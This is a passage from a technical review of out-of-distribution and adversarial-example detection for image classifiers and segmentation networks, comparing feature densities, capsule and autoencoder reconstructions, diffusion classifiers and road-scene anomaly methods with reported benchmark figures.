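A deterministic path maps the features to a point in a Gaussian noise distribution. The exact log density of the features is the log density of that endpoint plus a correction for how much the path stretches space, as in a normalizing flow. The endpoint density omits the correction. The third score compares the classifier's five most probable labels. A softmax turns the model's noise-prediction errors under these labels into probabilities, and the largest probability is the score.

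The table gives AUROC in percent for near and far novelty. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from the input's features to those of similar training images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact density | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| Endpoint density | 89.4 / 92.5 | 75.9 / 78.1 | 59.1 / 71.1 |
| Label comparison | 87.7 / 90.4 | 79.5 / 76.8 | 80.9 / 85.7 |
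| Calibrated softmax | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

On CIFAR-10 the densities are competitive, so a strong density model of features avoids the reversed rankings seen with pixels. On ImageNet-200 the exact density is close to chance on near novelty. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes, but a single Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, which is smaller and simpler, did far better there, reaching 70.9%.

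In their experiments, giving the diffusion model the class, so that it estimated p(x|y) instead of p(x), changed the exact density's AUROC by about 0.1 points or less on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and lowered it by 2 to 3 points on ImageNet-200. The small effect on CIFAR is unsurprising if the classifier's label usually fits the features, because the label term can then add only a few nats.

The label comparison still worked on ImageNet-200, where density failed. But like softmax confidence, it measures how clearly one label beats the others, and it scored 0.4 to 5.1 points below calibrated softmax in all six comparisons. It may largely reproduce information already in the classifier's output, using much more computation.

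### How much novelty the features retain

Li and colleagues asked how well any detector could do with a given classifier's features. They trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and novel inputs, then tested it on new examples from the same two datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from classes outside the ImageNet-1K label set, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect even with the features of ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pre-trained on internet images.

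"Irreducible" is too strong a word for this shortfall, since a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one cannot. Still, the best real detector consistently scored below the oracle, which had access to the outliers that real detectors lack.

Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant directions, as Ren and colleagues had argued. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose how many principal components of the features to keep, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals, so no single selection would have worked for all three. Relative Mahalanobis, which selects directions using only familiar data, gave little or no improvement for the transformers.

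A classifier's features can lack the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the planes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs from these familiar classes with an AUROC of just 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs share those features, so cats and dogs overlapped almost completely in feature space.

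Li and colleagues also varied the covariance in the Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's features, moving it in steps from the estimated Σ to the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. At each step the model fitted familiar test images less well and detected ImageNet-OOD better. A possible explanation, based on the eigenvector analysis, is that directions of low variance no longer count as much as the others when the identity matrix is used. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also improved detection by adjusting the covariance, raising the average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

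This conflicts with Järve and colleagues' conclusion that better density estimators are better at detecting novel inputs, and with an early test by Lee and colleagues in which Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet. Scale may explain the disagreement, because ImageNet-200 was the exception in Järve and colleagues' own results. Either way, a developer cannot choose a feature model for novelty detection by how well it fits familiar data.

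### Why the check is not independent

A density model of the features, however good, cannot distinguish two images that produce the same features. If the three-class network gives a dog the features of a cat, it will label the dog "cat", and the dog will then pass a check against the features of cats. The verifier repeats the classifier's error because both depend on the same representation. A separate model of the pixels would not depend on that representation, but it would again have to model all the irrelevant detail.

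One response is to change what the classifier learns. Wu and colleagues replace its last linear layer with trainable class means and a trainable covariance, and train the whole network on familiar images and a collection of outliers. This training favors features that distinguish familiar inputs from those outliers, though not necessarily from others. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.1% to 96.4%, and the false positive rate against CIFAR-100 was 22.4%.

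Another option is to include earlier layers, which retain more of the image. In one of the medical-image tests in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the Mahalanobis score from several layers had an AUROC of 91.8% on near novelty, compared with 63.2% for the last layer alone and only 52.2% for the relative version. But the multi-layer score also separated ordinary familiar images from those taken under changed conditions, with an AUROC of 99.2%. A hospital using this score would have most familiar images rejected after such a change, even if it wanted the classifier to keep working on them.

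## Tests against inputs built to fool the classifier

Checking an input against its label looks most promising when someone has altered the input on purpose. An altered picture of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" still looks like a cat, so it should be implausible as a dog. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) argue in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that a perfect generative model would reveal the mismatch unless the altered picture is ambiguous.

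The argument assumes a perfect generative model, but in the Glow model of Fetaya and colleagues, a wrong label changed the density much less than ordinary differences between photographs did. The argument also assumes that the attacker ignores the verifier.

### Attacking the classifier or the whole system

In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker tries only to change the classifier's label, while in an adaptive attack they also try to get past the verifier. Either kind can be white-box, meaning the attacker knows all of a network's parameters, or black-box, meaning they do not. A white-box attack on the classifier is still non-adaptive if the attacker ignores the verifier. The Deep Verifier Network's high AUROCs on adversarial examples all come from attacks of this kind.

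A detector's success rate can depend heavily on whether the attack was designed to evade it. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier detector that caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. A later attack designed against that detector cut the figure to less than 2%.

Every test also limits how much the attacker may change an image. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The L∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single value, the L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 size is the number of pixels changed.

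### Reconstructing the image from the winning capsule

Each unit in an ordinary neural network outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, which indicates whether a feature is present and describes it. The last layer of a capsule network has one capsule per class. For a handwritten 7, the numbers in the vector from the predicted class's capsule, called pose parameters, might describe the slant and thickness of the strokes.

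Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned this into a check on the label:

1. The network classifies the image, which selects the winning capsule.
2. The system sets the pose parameters of all the other capsules to zero.
3. A small decoder turns the remaining parameters into an image.
4. The system rejects the input if its Euclidean distance from that image exceeds a threshold that 95% of validation images pass.

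This is a form of generate-and-compare in which the classifier supplies the description of the input. It adds little computation, but the check depends on the classifier.

Qin and colleagues tested the method more fully on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and SVHN house numbers. They compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks of the same size, one masked and one unmasked. The masked network divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class and reconstructs the image from the predicted class's group. The unmasked network uses the whole layer, so the predicted label does not directly affect the reconstruction.

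The table gives the undetected rate, the percentage of all attacked images that received a wrong label and passed the check. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that changes the image in many small steps, and any wrong label counts as a success. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. Each cell gives the rate for the non-adaptive attack first, then the adaptive one.

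| Dataset | Capsule network | Masked convolutional | Unmasked convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 / 37.9 | 0 / 87.7 | 0 / 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51 / 75.5 | 24 / 86.0 | 34 / 90.0 |
| House numbers | 68 / 97.5 | 89 / 99.5 | 92 / 99.9 |

On MNIST, the check appeared perfect against non-adaptive attacks, which aren't designed to evade it, but it missed some that were. It was weak even against non-adaptive attacks on images of house numbers, where the Carlini–Wagner attack got 94% of images past the capsule network. Qin and colleagues suggest that pixel distance is a poor measure of visual similarity for colour images.

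They also argue that having to evade the check makes it much harder to change the label. This was true for targeted attacks on MNIST, where the share of images given the wrong label the attacker wanted fell from 86% to 51%. On the other two datasets, the capsule network's misclassification rates fell by at most about two percentage points, whether or not the attacker wanted a particular label.

Using the label did not consistently protect the convolutional networks. Against adaptive attacks on MNIST, the masked version did slightly better than the unmasked one when the attacker sought a particular label (68.1% undetected, compared with 71.2%), but much worse when the attacker sought any wrong label. The evidence from capsule networks is more favourable. On CIFAR-10, the version that reconstructed the image from only the winning capsule detected more adaptive attacks than the version that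 used all the capsules.

Qin and colleagues found that the check worked much better on Corrupted MNIST, whose digits are distorted by effects such as blur, fog and rotation but not designed to deceive it. When the contrast was reduced, the capsule network misread 92% of the digits, but the check rejected all of those mistakes. For the masked and unmasked networks, the check missed mistakes on 32.6% and 49.4% of the images, respectively. Across all the corruptions, the capsule network's undetected mistakes never exceeded 4.1% of the images.

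### When the altered image resembles its new class

Both capsule papers argue that some of these undetected images are not really adversarial. If an attacker has to make a 5 look like a 0 before the network classifies it as a 0 and reconstructs it well, the new label is arguably correct.

Frosst and colleagues found that several house-number images altered to be labelled "0" did look like zeros. On Fashion-MNIST, images made to fool the capsule network resembled the target class, but those made to fool the convolutional networks did not. However, these attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.01 in each of 100 steps, which is enough in principle to turn a black pixel white, so an attacker can draw a real zero.

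Qin and colleagues used a limit of about 0.1 for their house-number examples, which makes the resemblance more meaningful. Many of the images that fooled the capsule network again looked like zeros, but this rarely happened with the convolutional networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the success of attacks on the capsule network also depended strongly on how similar the two classes were. A network that uses the same features as people should confuse a shirt with a T-shirt more readily than a bag with a sweater.

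The examples were a random sample of successful attacks, but neither paper reports asking people to label them. It is therefore unknown how many of the images behind the 97.5% undetected rate on house numbers are ones that people would also assign to the new class. The reply is a weak defense of the convolutional networks, because their altered images mostly kept their original appearance.

Both papers predict difficulties with more complex photographs. Qin and colleagues point out that an ImageNet picture contains other objects and a background, so it makes little sense to reconstruct the whole picture from a description of one object.

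### A separate autoencoder for each digit

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) replaced the ordinary classifier with generative models. Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains one variational autoencoder per digit and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. An attacker must therefore fool the generative models to change the label, and there is no separate verifier to catch the error.

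An autoencoder's encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so the system uses it only in training. At test time, it searches for the best code z for each class y by trying 8,000 random codes and refining the best one in 50 steps. The class then gets the score

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [log p(x|z) − KL(N(z, σ) ‖ N(0, 1))]

This is the autoencoder's usual lower bound, computed at a single code, with the second term acting as a penalty on unusual codes. To turn the scores into probabilities, the system uses

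p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y(x)) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c(x)) + η)

where α is a scale and η a small positive constant. If the image fits none of the digits, η dominates every term and all the digits get nearly equal probabilities. This addresses the weakness of softmax on unfamiliar inputs. When Schott and colleagues altered random noise to maximise confidence, an ordinary network gave unrecognisable images more than 90% confidence, but analysis by synthesis did not.

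The decoder's Gaussian distribution also makes a robustness bound possible, because the log density falls with the squared distance between the input and the decoder's output. Suppose the nearest image that the correct class's decoder can produce is at distance d_y from the input, and the nearest from another class is at distance d_c. A change of L2 size ε can increase the first distance to at most d_y + ε and reduce the second to at least d_c − ε. Leaving aside the penalty on codes, the label cannot change as long as

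ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2

With the penalty included, the guaranteed size averaged 0.690 over the MNIST test set. A change of that size could alter one pixel by 69% of the range from black to white, or all 784 pixels by about 2.5% each. An earlier method had guaranteed 0.48. The guarantee holds for any attack, adaptive or not, provided the search finds the nearest image for each class.

Schott and colleagues then tested the model against a large collection of actual attacks. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly after the most effective attack on each image. Adversarial training means training a network on altered images. The last column is for a version of analysis by synthesis that rounds every pixel to black or white.

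| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Analysis by synthesis | With rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size of 1.5 | 8 | 35 | 80 | 39 |
| L∞ size of 0.3 | 0 | 88 | 8 | 77 |
| 12 pixels | 19 | 0 | 78 | 82 |

Adversarial training did best only against the type and size of change it had trained on. The basic generative model had almost no resistance to L∞ changes but resisted the other two types well. Rounding pixel values fixed this weakness, but it also raised an ordinary network's accuracy in the L∞ test from 0% to 64%, so much of the improvement comes from MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels and not from p(x|y).

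One attack in the collection was designed for this model. It left 85% of the images correctly classified at the L2 limit, making it slightly less effective than two of the general attacks, which each left 83%. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search over codes prevents attackers from computing exact gradients, which may have given their model an unfair advantage. In their examples, the smallest changes that fooled the model tended to produce digits that a person might also find ambiguous.

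These are some of the best results for class-conditional densities, but they cover only digits. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the same approach classified just 54% of unaltered images correctly.

### Deep Bayes and three rules for rejecting an input

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also built classifiers from variational autoencoders, under the name deep Bayes. Instead of searching for a code, the system averages over ten codes sampled from the encoder for each label. They tested three rules for rejecting an input:

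- Marginal detection rejects an input if log p(x) is too low.
- Logit detection rejects it if log p(x, ŷ) is too low for the predicted label ŷ.
- Divergence detection rejects it if the predicted probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of that class.

Logit detection, which uses log p(x, ŷ), is equivalent to the check that Che and colleagues propose, which uses log p(x|ŷ). The two quantities differ only by log p(ŷ), which is constant within a class, and each class has its own threshold. Marginal detection uses only log p(x), and divergence detection works with any classifier. The thresholds reject 5% of unaltered training images.

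The models classified MNIST well but got less than half of CIFAR-10 right. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma therefore used photographs from only two classes, planes and frogs, which the models classified with about 90% accuracy. In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. The generative classifiers generally resisted these attacks better than ordinary ones. On MNIST, marginal and logit detection caught the attacks once the L∞ change reached 0.3, which is plainly visible. On planes and frogs, both failed at 0.1, though that change was also visible.

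The paper's appendix describes an adaptive attack that can put more or less weight on evading the detector. The table shows its effect on one of the MNIST models when the detector uses the logit rule and the L∞ limit is 0.2. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of images misclassified multiplied by the share of those that escape detection.

| Weight on evasion | Still correct (%) | Successful attacks detected (%) | Wrong and undetected (%) |
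|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 90.7 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 44.6 | 69.9 | 17 |
| 1 | 71.2 | 22.4 | 22 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 11.5 | 8 |

At the best of these weights, the attacker defeats both the classifier and the detector on about 22% of images, and the figure is the same for a second model. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma are right that fooling one makes the other harder to fool, but these results contradict their conclusion that the attack cannot break both together.

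The conclusion is harder to defend for images of planes and frogs. Two models kept accuracies of about 60% and 30% under the adaptive attack, and the logit rule caught only about 6% and 1% of the successful attacks. The attack therefore succeeded undetected on roughly 38% of images for the first model and 69% for the second. Changing the weight hardly affected these results. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma conjecture that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region close to real images where the model's density is wrongly high. They blame squared pixel error, which is poorly suited to photographs.

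Training generative classifiers on the internal features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network instead of on pixels raised accuracy on all ten classes to around 90%. It also improved robustness and logit detection, but these tests again used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

### The same attack fails on digits and succeeds on photographs

Fetaya and colleagues attacked their class-conditional Glow models with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows the model's gradients, and the boundary attack, which uses only the system's decisions. The detector rejected images with a low p(x). A threshold on p(x|ŷ) would have given almost the same results. The same Glow model chose the label ŷ, so log p(x|ŷ) exceeds log p(x) by only 0 to 2.3 nats.

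The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed the label without being detected. Each pair of figures is for the two versions of the model that classify well, with the version that has the added classification loss listed first.

| Dataset and attack | Aimed at the classifier | Aimed at classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0 / 1 | 17 / 14 |
| MNIST, boundary | 43 / 36 | 0 / 0 |
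| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67 / 72 | 100 / 100 |

The adaptive boundary attack failed on every MNIST image and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images had an L2 norm of at most 33/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, would shift each value by about 0.6 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

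Fetaya and colleagues link the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 to their experiments with blended images. The adaptive boundary attack moves through the region between two real images, and the detector rejects images in that region on MNIST but accepts them on CIFAR-10.

The 0% on MNIST does not mean that the detector is secure there, because the version of the attack that ignored the detector got past it on 43% and 36% of images, and a better adaptive attack should do at least as well. If Fetaya and colleagues had tried only the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, even in its adaptive form, they would have reported a detector that failed at most 6% of the time. They point out that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma did not try the boundary attack.

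These experiments also don't show how well a verifier would work alongside a separate classifier. An attacker would have to fool both models with the same change, which might be harder, but a flow that accepts nearly any blend of two photographs would add little protection.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models fit photographs much better than the autoencoders and flows in these tests. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns a diffusion model into a generative CIFAR-10 classifier that chooses the label with the lowest average noise-prediction error.

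Their full system slightly changes each image before classifying it, to increase the image's likelihood under the model when no label is given. This should undo some of the attacker's changes. They tested 512 images with attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Unaltered | L∞ size of 8/255 | L2 size of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
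| Adversarial training on L∞ changes | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| Likelihood step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Likelihood step, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Two other earlier generative classifiers scored 0% under both attacks. The diffusion classifier is clearly more robust than any of them, but in the L∞ test most of the full system's robustness comes from the likelihood step, which does not use the label. Replacing the ordinary classifier with the diffusion classifier after that step adds four points in the L∞ test and seven in the L2 test. A network adversarially trained on L2 changes scored even higher in the L2 test, at 84.8%.

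Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust. However, their ideal model has the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images. In effect, it has memorised the original of each attacked image and its correct label, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would classify photographs it hadn't seen.

The strength of the adaptive attacks is also uncertain. Exact gradients required so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute them only when the likelihood step made one adjustment instead of the usual five. With one adjustment, an approximate attack was almost as strong, leaving accuracy at 69.9%, compared with 69.5% under the exact attack. An attack that tried to give the altered image a high likelihood in advance was no more effective. These checks are reassuring, but none applies exact gradients to the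 full system.

Other defences based on diffusion models have done worse in later tests, which is a reason for caution. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Its reported accuracy against L∞ attacks was 71.3%, but Chen and colleagues reduced it to 44.5% with a stronger attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites evaluations that found that the robustness gains from diffusion models had been overestimated. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training.

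Some high accuracies may come from attacks that barely affect the model. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion, used as a classifier without further training, was 79.5% accurate under an L∞ attack and 81.2% accurate under an L2 attack, both with a limit of 0.05. An L2 limit of 0.05 is far stricter than an L∞ limit of 0.05, which allows every pixel to change by that amount. The similar accuracies therefore suggest that neither attack was well suited to the diffusion classifier.

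A mathematical guarantee avoids the problem of weak attacks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, obtained one by classifying many noisy copies of each image and taking a vote. If the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label at most p_B, no change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. The shares are estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

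On CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed a correct label for 82.2% of images at an L2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These radii are too small to cover the L∞ attacks in the table, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74. They cover the changes of about 0.13 that fooled the Glow models on every CIFAR-10 image. Classifying photographs by p(x|y) can therefore withstand attacks of that size if the generative model is good enough and noise smooths its decisions. However, the guarantee applies to a comparison between labels, so it does not cover a verifier that puts a threshold on p(x|ŷ).

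## Evidence from applications: road scenes, medical scans and text

Most benchmark images show one object and have one label, but a car's camera records a whole street, and the software has to label everything in it. Semantic segmentation networks do this by labelling every pixel. Many learn from Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 19 evaluation classes, such as road, car and person. A network trained on it has to give one of these labels even to pixels that show a cow or a lost tyre.

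### Redrawing a street from its label map

In the method of Lis and colleagues, a generator redraws the street from the network's label map alone. If the network labels a box on the road as "road", the generator draws bare asphalt there. A discrepancy network then takes the photograph, the redrawn image and the label map, and marks the pixels where the two images differ meaningfully.

The network that compares the original image with the redrawn one has to learn which differences matter, because the label map doesn't specify colours or textures and a blue car may be redrawn as red. Lis and colleagues trained this network without any examples of unexpected objects. They took correct label maps, gave some objects random wrong labels, redrew the streets from the altered maps and trained the network to find the altered objects. MoodCat later trained its scorer in much the same way.

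The method was tested on two sets of photographs. Lost and Found shows small items, such as cargo and toys, left on German streets. Road Anomaly, created for the study, has 60 photographs of animals, rocks and other objects on or near roads. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) lists pixel-level AUROCs of 82% on Lost and Found and 83% on Road Anomaly. The Lost and Found figure rises to 93% when only the road area is counted. The method outperformed two measures of the network's uncertainty and an autoencoder trained on patches of road.

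Haldimann, Blum and colleagues had much less success with a similar design in *This is not what I imagined* (2019). They trained the comparison network on small patches, pairing each real patch with its redrawn version and with a redrawn patch from another scene. On 100 photographs containing boats or snow, their best version had an AUROC of 54.7%, compared with 72.6% for the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The test also counted ordinary labelling mistakes, which probably helped softmax entropy. They report that the generator's training never converged and that slight differences in brightness always triggered a detection.

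In *Synthesize then Compare*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for unexpected objects using a newer generator, without the trained comparison. Their system, SynthCP, measures the cosine distance at each pixel between the segmentation network's last-layer features for the two images. They tested it on StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes with 250 types of unexpected object. In the table, unexpected pixels are the positives, so the false positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the system catches 95% of unexpected ones. All figures are percentages.

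| Score | AUROC | False positive rate | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.7 | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| SynthCP without filter | 81.9 | 46.0 | 8.1 |
| SynthCP with filter | 88.5 | 28.4 | 9.3 |

Without the filter, SynthCP is worse than softmax on two of the three measures. Where the network's confidence p exceeds 99.9%, the filter replaces the SynthCP score with 1 − p. This removes many false alarms caused by poor redrawing, but it also prevents the verifier from catching the network's most confident errors, which are the main reason to add a verifier. If the network labels a box as road with 99.95% confidence, the box gets a score of 0.0005, however much the redrawn picture differs from the original.

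### What a label map fixes in advance

A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and the label "car" fits any car, at any angle, against any background. A label map of 1024 by 512 pixels, with 19 possible labels for each pixel, could carry up to 2.2 million bits. Real maps carry far less because neighbouring pixels usually share a label, but they still specify the position, outline and category of everything in the scene.

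A generator that receives only one label must therefore get the layout from the input image, which is why MoodCat and DiffGuard limit how much the generator copies. A generator that works from a label map needs no such limits because it never receives the image. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 irrelevant numbers, the map would supply many of those numbers without revealing the informative one. The generator still has to fill in colours, textures and lighting, so the comparison must ignore differences in them, which can be hard, as Haldimann and colleagues found with brightness.

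With a map, the verifier can also locate an error within the image. An ordinary classifier produces only a single label, which the verifier can judge only for the image as a whole. Success on road scenes is therefore weak evidence that the same check would work on an ordinary classifier's predictions.

Some information about an unexpected object can still reach the generator through the label map. If the network outlines an animal and labels it "person", the generator draws a person of that shape, and the discrepancy network may miss the difference. Lis and colleagues found such failures with animals and with hay labelled "vegetation". They note that the car would still have an obstacle on its map. The method also flagged familiar things that looked unusual, such as an odd fence and a dark sky.

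Lis and colleagues also used redrawing to detect adversarial attacks and reported AUROCs of 98% to 100% on Cityscapes and 90% to 100% on BDD100K, another driving dataset. These attacks aimed to change the label of every pixel, so the redrawn street looked nothing like the photograph. An attack that erased a single pedestrian would be much harder to detect. The attacks were also non-adaptive. Lis and colleagues argue that their comparison is hard to attack because it has no usable gradients, but the boundary attack that defeated Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector doesn't need gradients.

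### Catching mistakes about familiar objects

Xia and colleagues also tested whether regeneration helps to find wrong labels on familiar objects, a test that the MoodCat and DiffGuard papers did not report. They trained a network to predict which Cityscapes pixels a segmentation network had mislabelled. A control network received the photograph and the label map but no redrawn image. The table gives AUPR in percent, with mislabelled pixels as the positives, for two segmentation networks.

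| Method | FCN-8 | DeepLab-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.3 | 48.5 |
| Trained network, no redrawn image | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| Trained network with redrawn image | 55.5 | 50.0 |

The redrawn image adds 3.4 points for one network and 1.2 for the other, and it doesn't lower the false positive rate. In Lis and colleagues' tests on unexpected objects, a version without the redrawn image was less accurate but still competitive. Redrawing the image seems to help, but a second network can do much of the checking by comparing the labels directly with the photograph. This makes it more likely that MoodCat's scorer also relies partly on the original image and label.

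The same approach can estimate the quality of a medical segmentation. Xia and colleagues used scans from 281 patients with pancreatic tumours, 81 of them for testing, and predicted how well a network's outline of each tumour overlapped with the true one. Their predictions correlated with the actual overlap at 0.61. A variational autoencoder that had learned the typical shapes of tumours reached 0.63, and combining the two methods raised the correlation to 0.68, so the regenerated scan evidently added information that the shape model lacked.

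### Later methods for road scenes

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two parts. The first part has 100 varied street photographs with unexpected objects anywhere in the scene, and the second has 327 photographs with obstacles on the road. The table gives AUPR in percent. Random scores would get about 14% on the first part and 0.3% on the second. The last two rows come from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026).

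| Method | Trained with outliers | Unexpected objects | Road obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Redrawing (Lis and colleagues) | No | 52.3 | 37.2 |
| SynBoost | Yes | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| PixOOD | No | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| LARAD | Yes | 96.6 | 90.6 |

In 2021, redrawing clearly beat softmax and Mahalanobis distance. SynBoost, from *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, improved on redrawing by adding measures of the network's uncertainty. Maximized entropy, which trains the segmentation network to make uncertain predictions on sample outliers, did much better than both. Even with a threshold chosen using the true labels, redrawing flagged 1,225 false regions in the 100 photographs and failed to match 153 of the 262 unexpected objects closely enough.

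Newer methods have widened the gap. Lis and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 83% on Road Anomaly, while *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 96.8% and Mu and colleagues report 99.1%. Mu and colleagues say the field has moved away from reconstruction because it takes too much computation. They trained their system, LARAD, on street scenes in which they moved ordinary roadside objects onto the road.

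Better segmentation networks account for part of this progress. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) computed the maximum logit with a network built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. The AUPR on road obstacles was 42.7%, slightly above the figure for redrawing. A fair comparison would also give redrawing a modern segmentation network and generator. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* notes that redrawing depends heavily on the quality of both, and its re-implementation improved on the original results.

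Class-conditional densities remain competitive in another form. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, explain how PixOOD, the best method in the table that uses no outliers, scores each small patch of an image. For every class c, it computes the patch's logit and its distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical patches of that class. It models these two numbers with a Gaussian and compares the density with a reference density for unfamiliar patches. It then converts the ratio into F_c, the share of familiar patches in class c that fit no better. The anomaly score is

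s = 1 − max_c F_c

A patch gets a high score if it fits none of the known classes. Like the original Mahalanobis method, PixOOD uses the best-fitting class rather than the predicted one, so it would not detect a familiar object with the wrong label.

In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) also model features, with a diffusion model that uses no labels. They give it one patch's features at a time, because a model that also received the neighbouring patches could use them to reconstruct an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues list the method's AUPR on road obstacles as 64.3%, well above the score for redrawing but below PixOOD's.

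A discriminative model can work better than a generative one for estimating a density ratio. Shoeb and colleagues describe UEM, a method that compares how well each pixel fits outliers with how well it fits familiar classes. On road obstacles, the generative version of UEM had an AUPR of 88.3%, while the discriminative version reached 94.4%.

### Scoring the whole frame

Many road benchmarks score only the pixels on the road. When de Martino and colleagues scored the entire frame on Lost and Found, PixOOD's average precision, a measure nearly equivalent to AUPR, fell from 87.5% to 0.2%. Obstacles make up about 0.12% of the pixels, so 0.2% is close to chance. At the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, PixOOD also flagged 70.5% of all other pixels.

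De Martino and colleagues attribute the collapse to false positives away from the road. They describe the dataset's labels as complete, but Chan and colleagues write that only obstacles and the road surface are labelled. Lis and colleagues found unexpected objects beside the road, such as a rubbish bin, that the dataset did not mark as obstacles. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore be correct detections, though probably not enough to explain a rate of 70.5%.

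Results were better on railway photographs with computer-inserted obstacles, where the benchmark scores the whole frame. The best version reached an average precision of 56.8%.

### Heart views in fetal ultrasound

A fetal ultrasound scan covers many parts of the body, so software that analyses the heart needs to recognise images of other parts. Mishra, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a verifier for this task in *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. The known classes are five standard views of the heart, and the unfamiliar images show the head, abdomen or femur.

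1. A classifier assigns one of the five heart views to the frame. It is 88% accurate on heart images.
2. A diffusion model regenerates the frame in 100 steps, guided by the predicted view and by a summary of the image in 128 numbers.
3. The classifier computes features for the original and regenerated frames, and their cosine similarity is the familiarity score.

The diffusion model was trained only on hearts, so it should turn an abdomen into a heart, making its output differ from the input frame. The test used 4,309 heart frames and 3,162 others. The system reached an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 64.6% for the best of three earlier methods. None of the three was a confidence score from the classifier already in the system.

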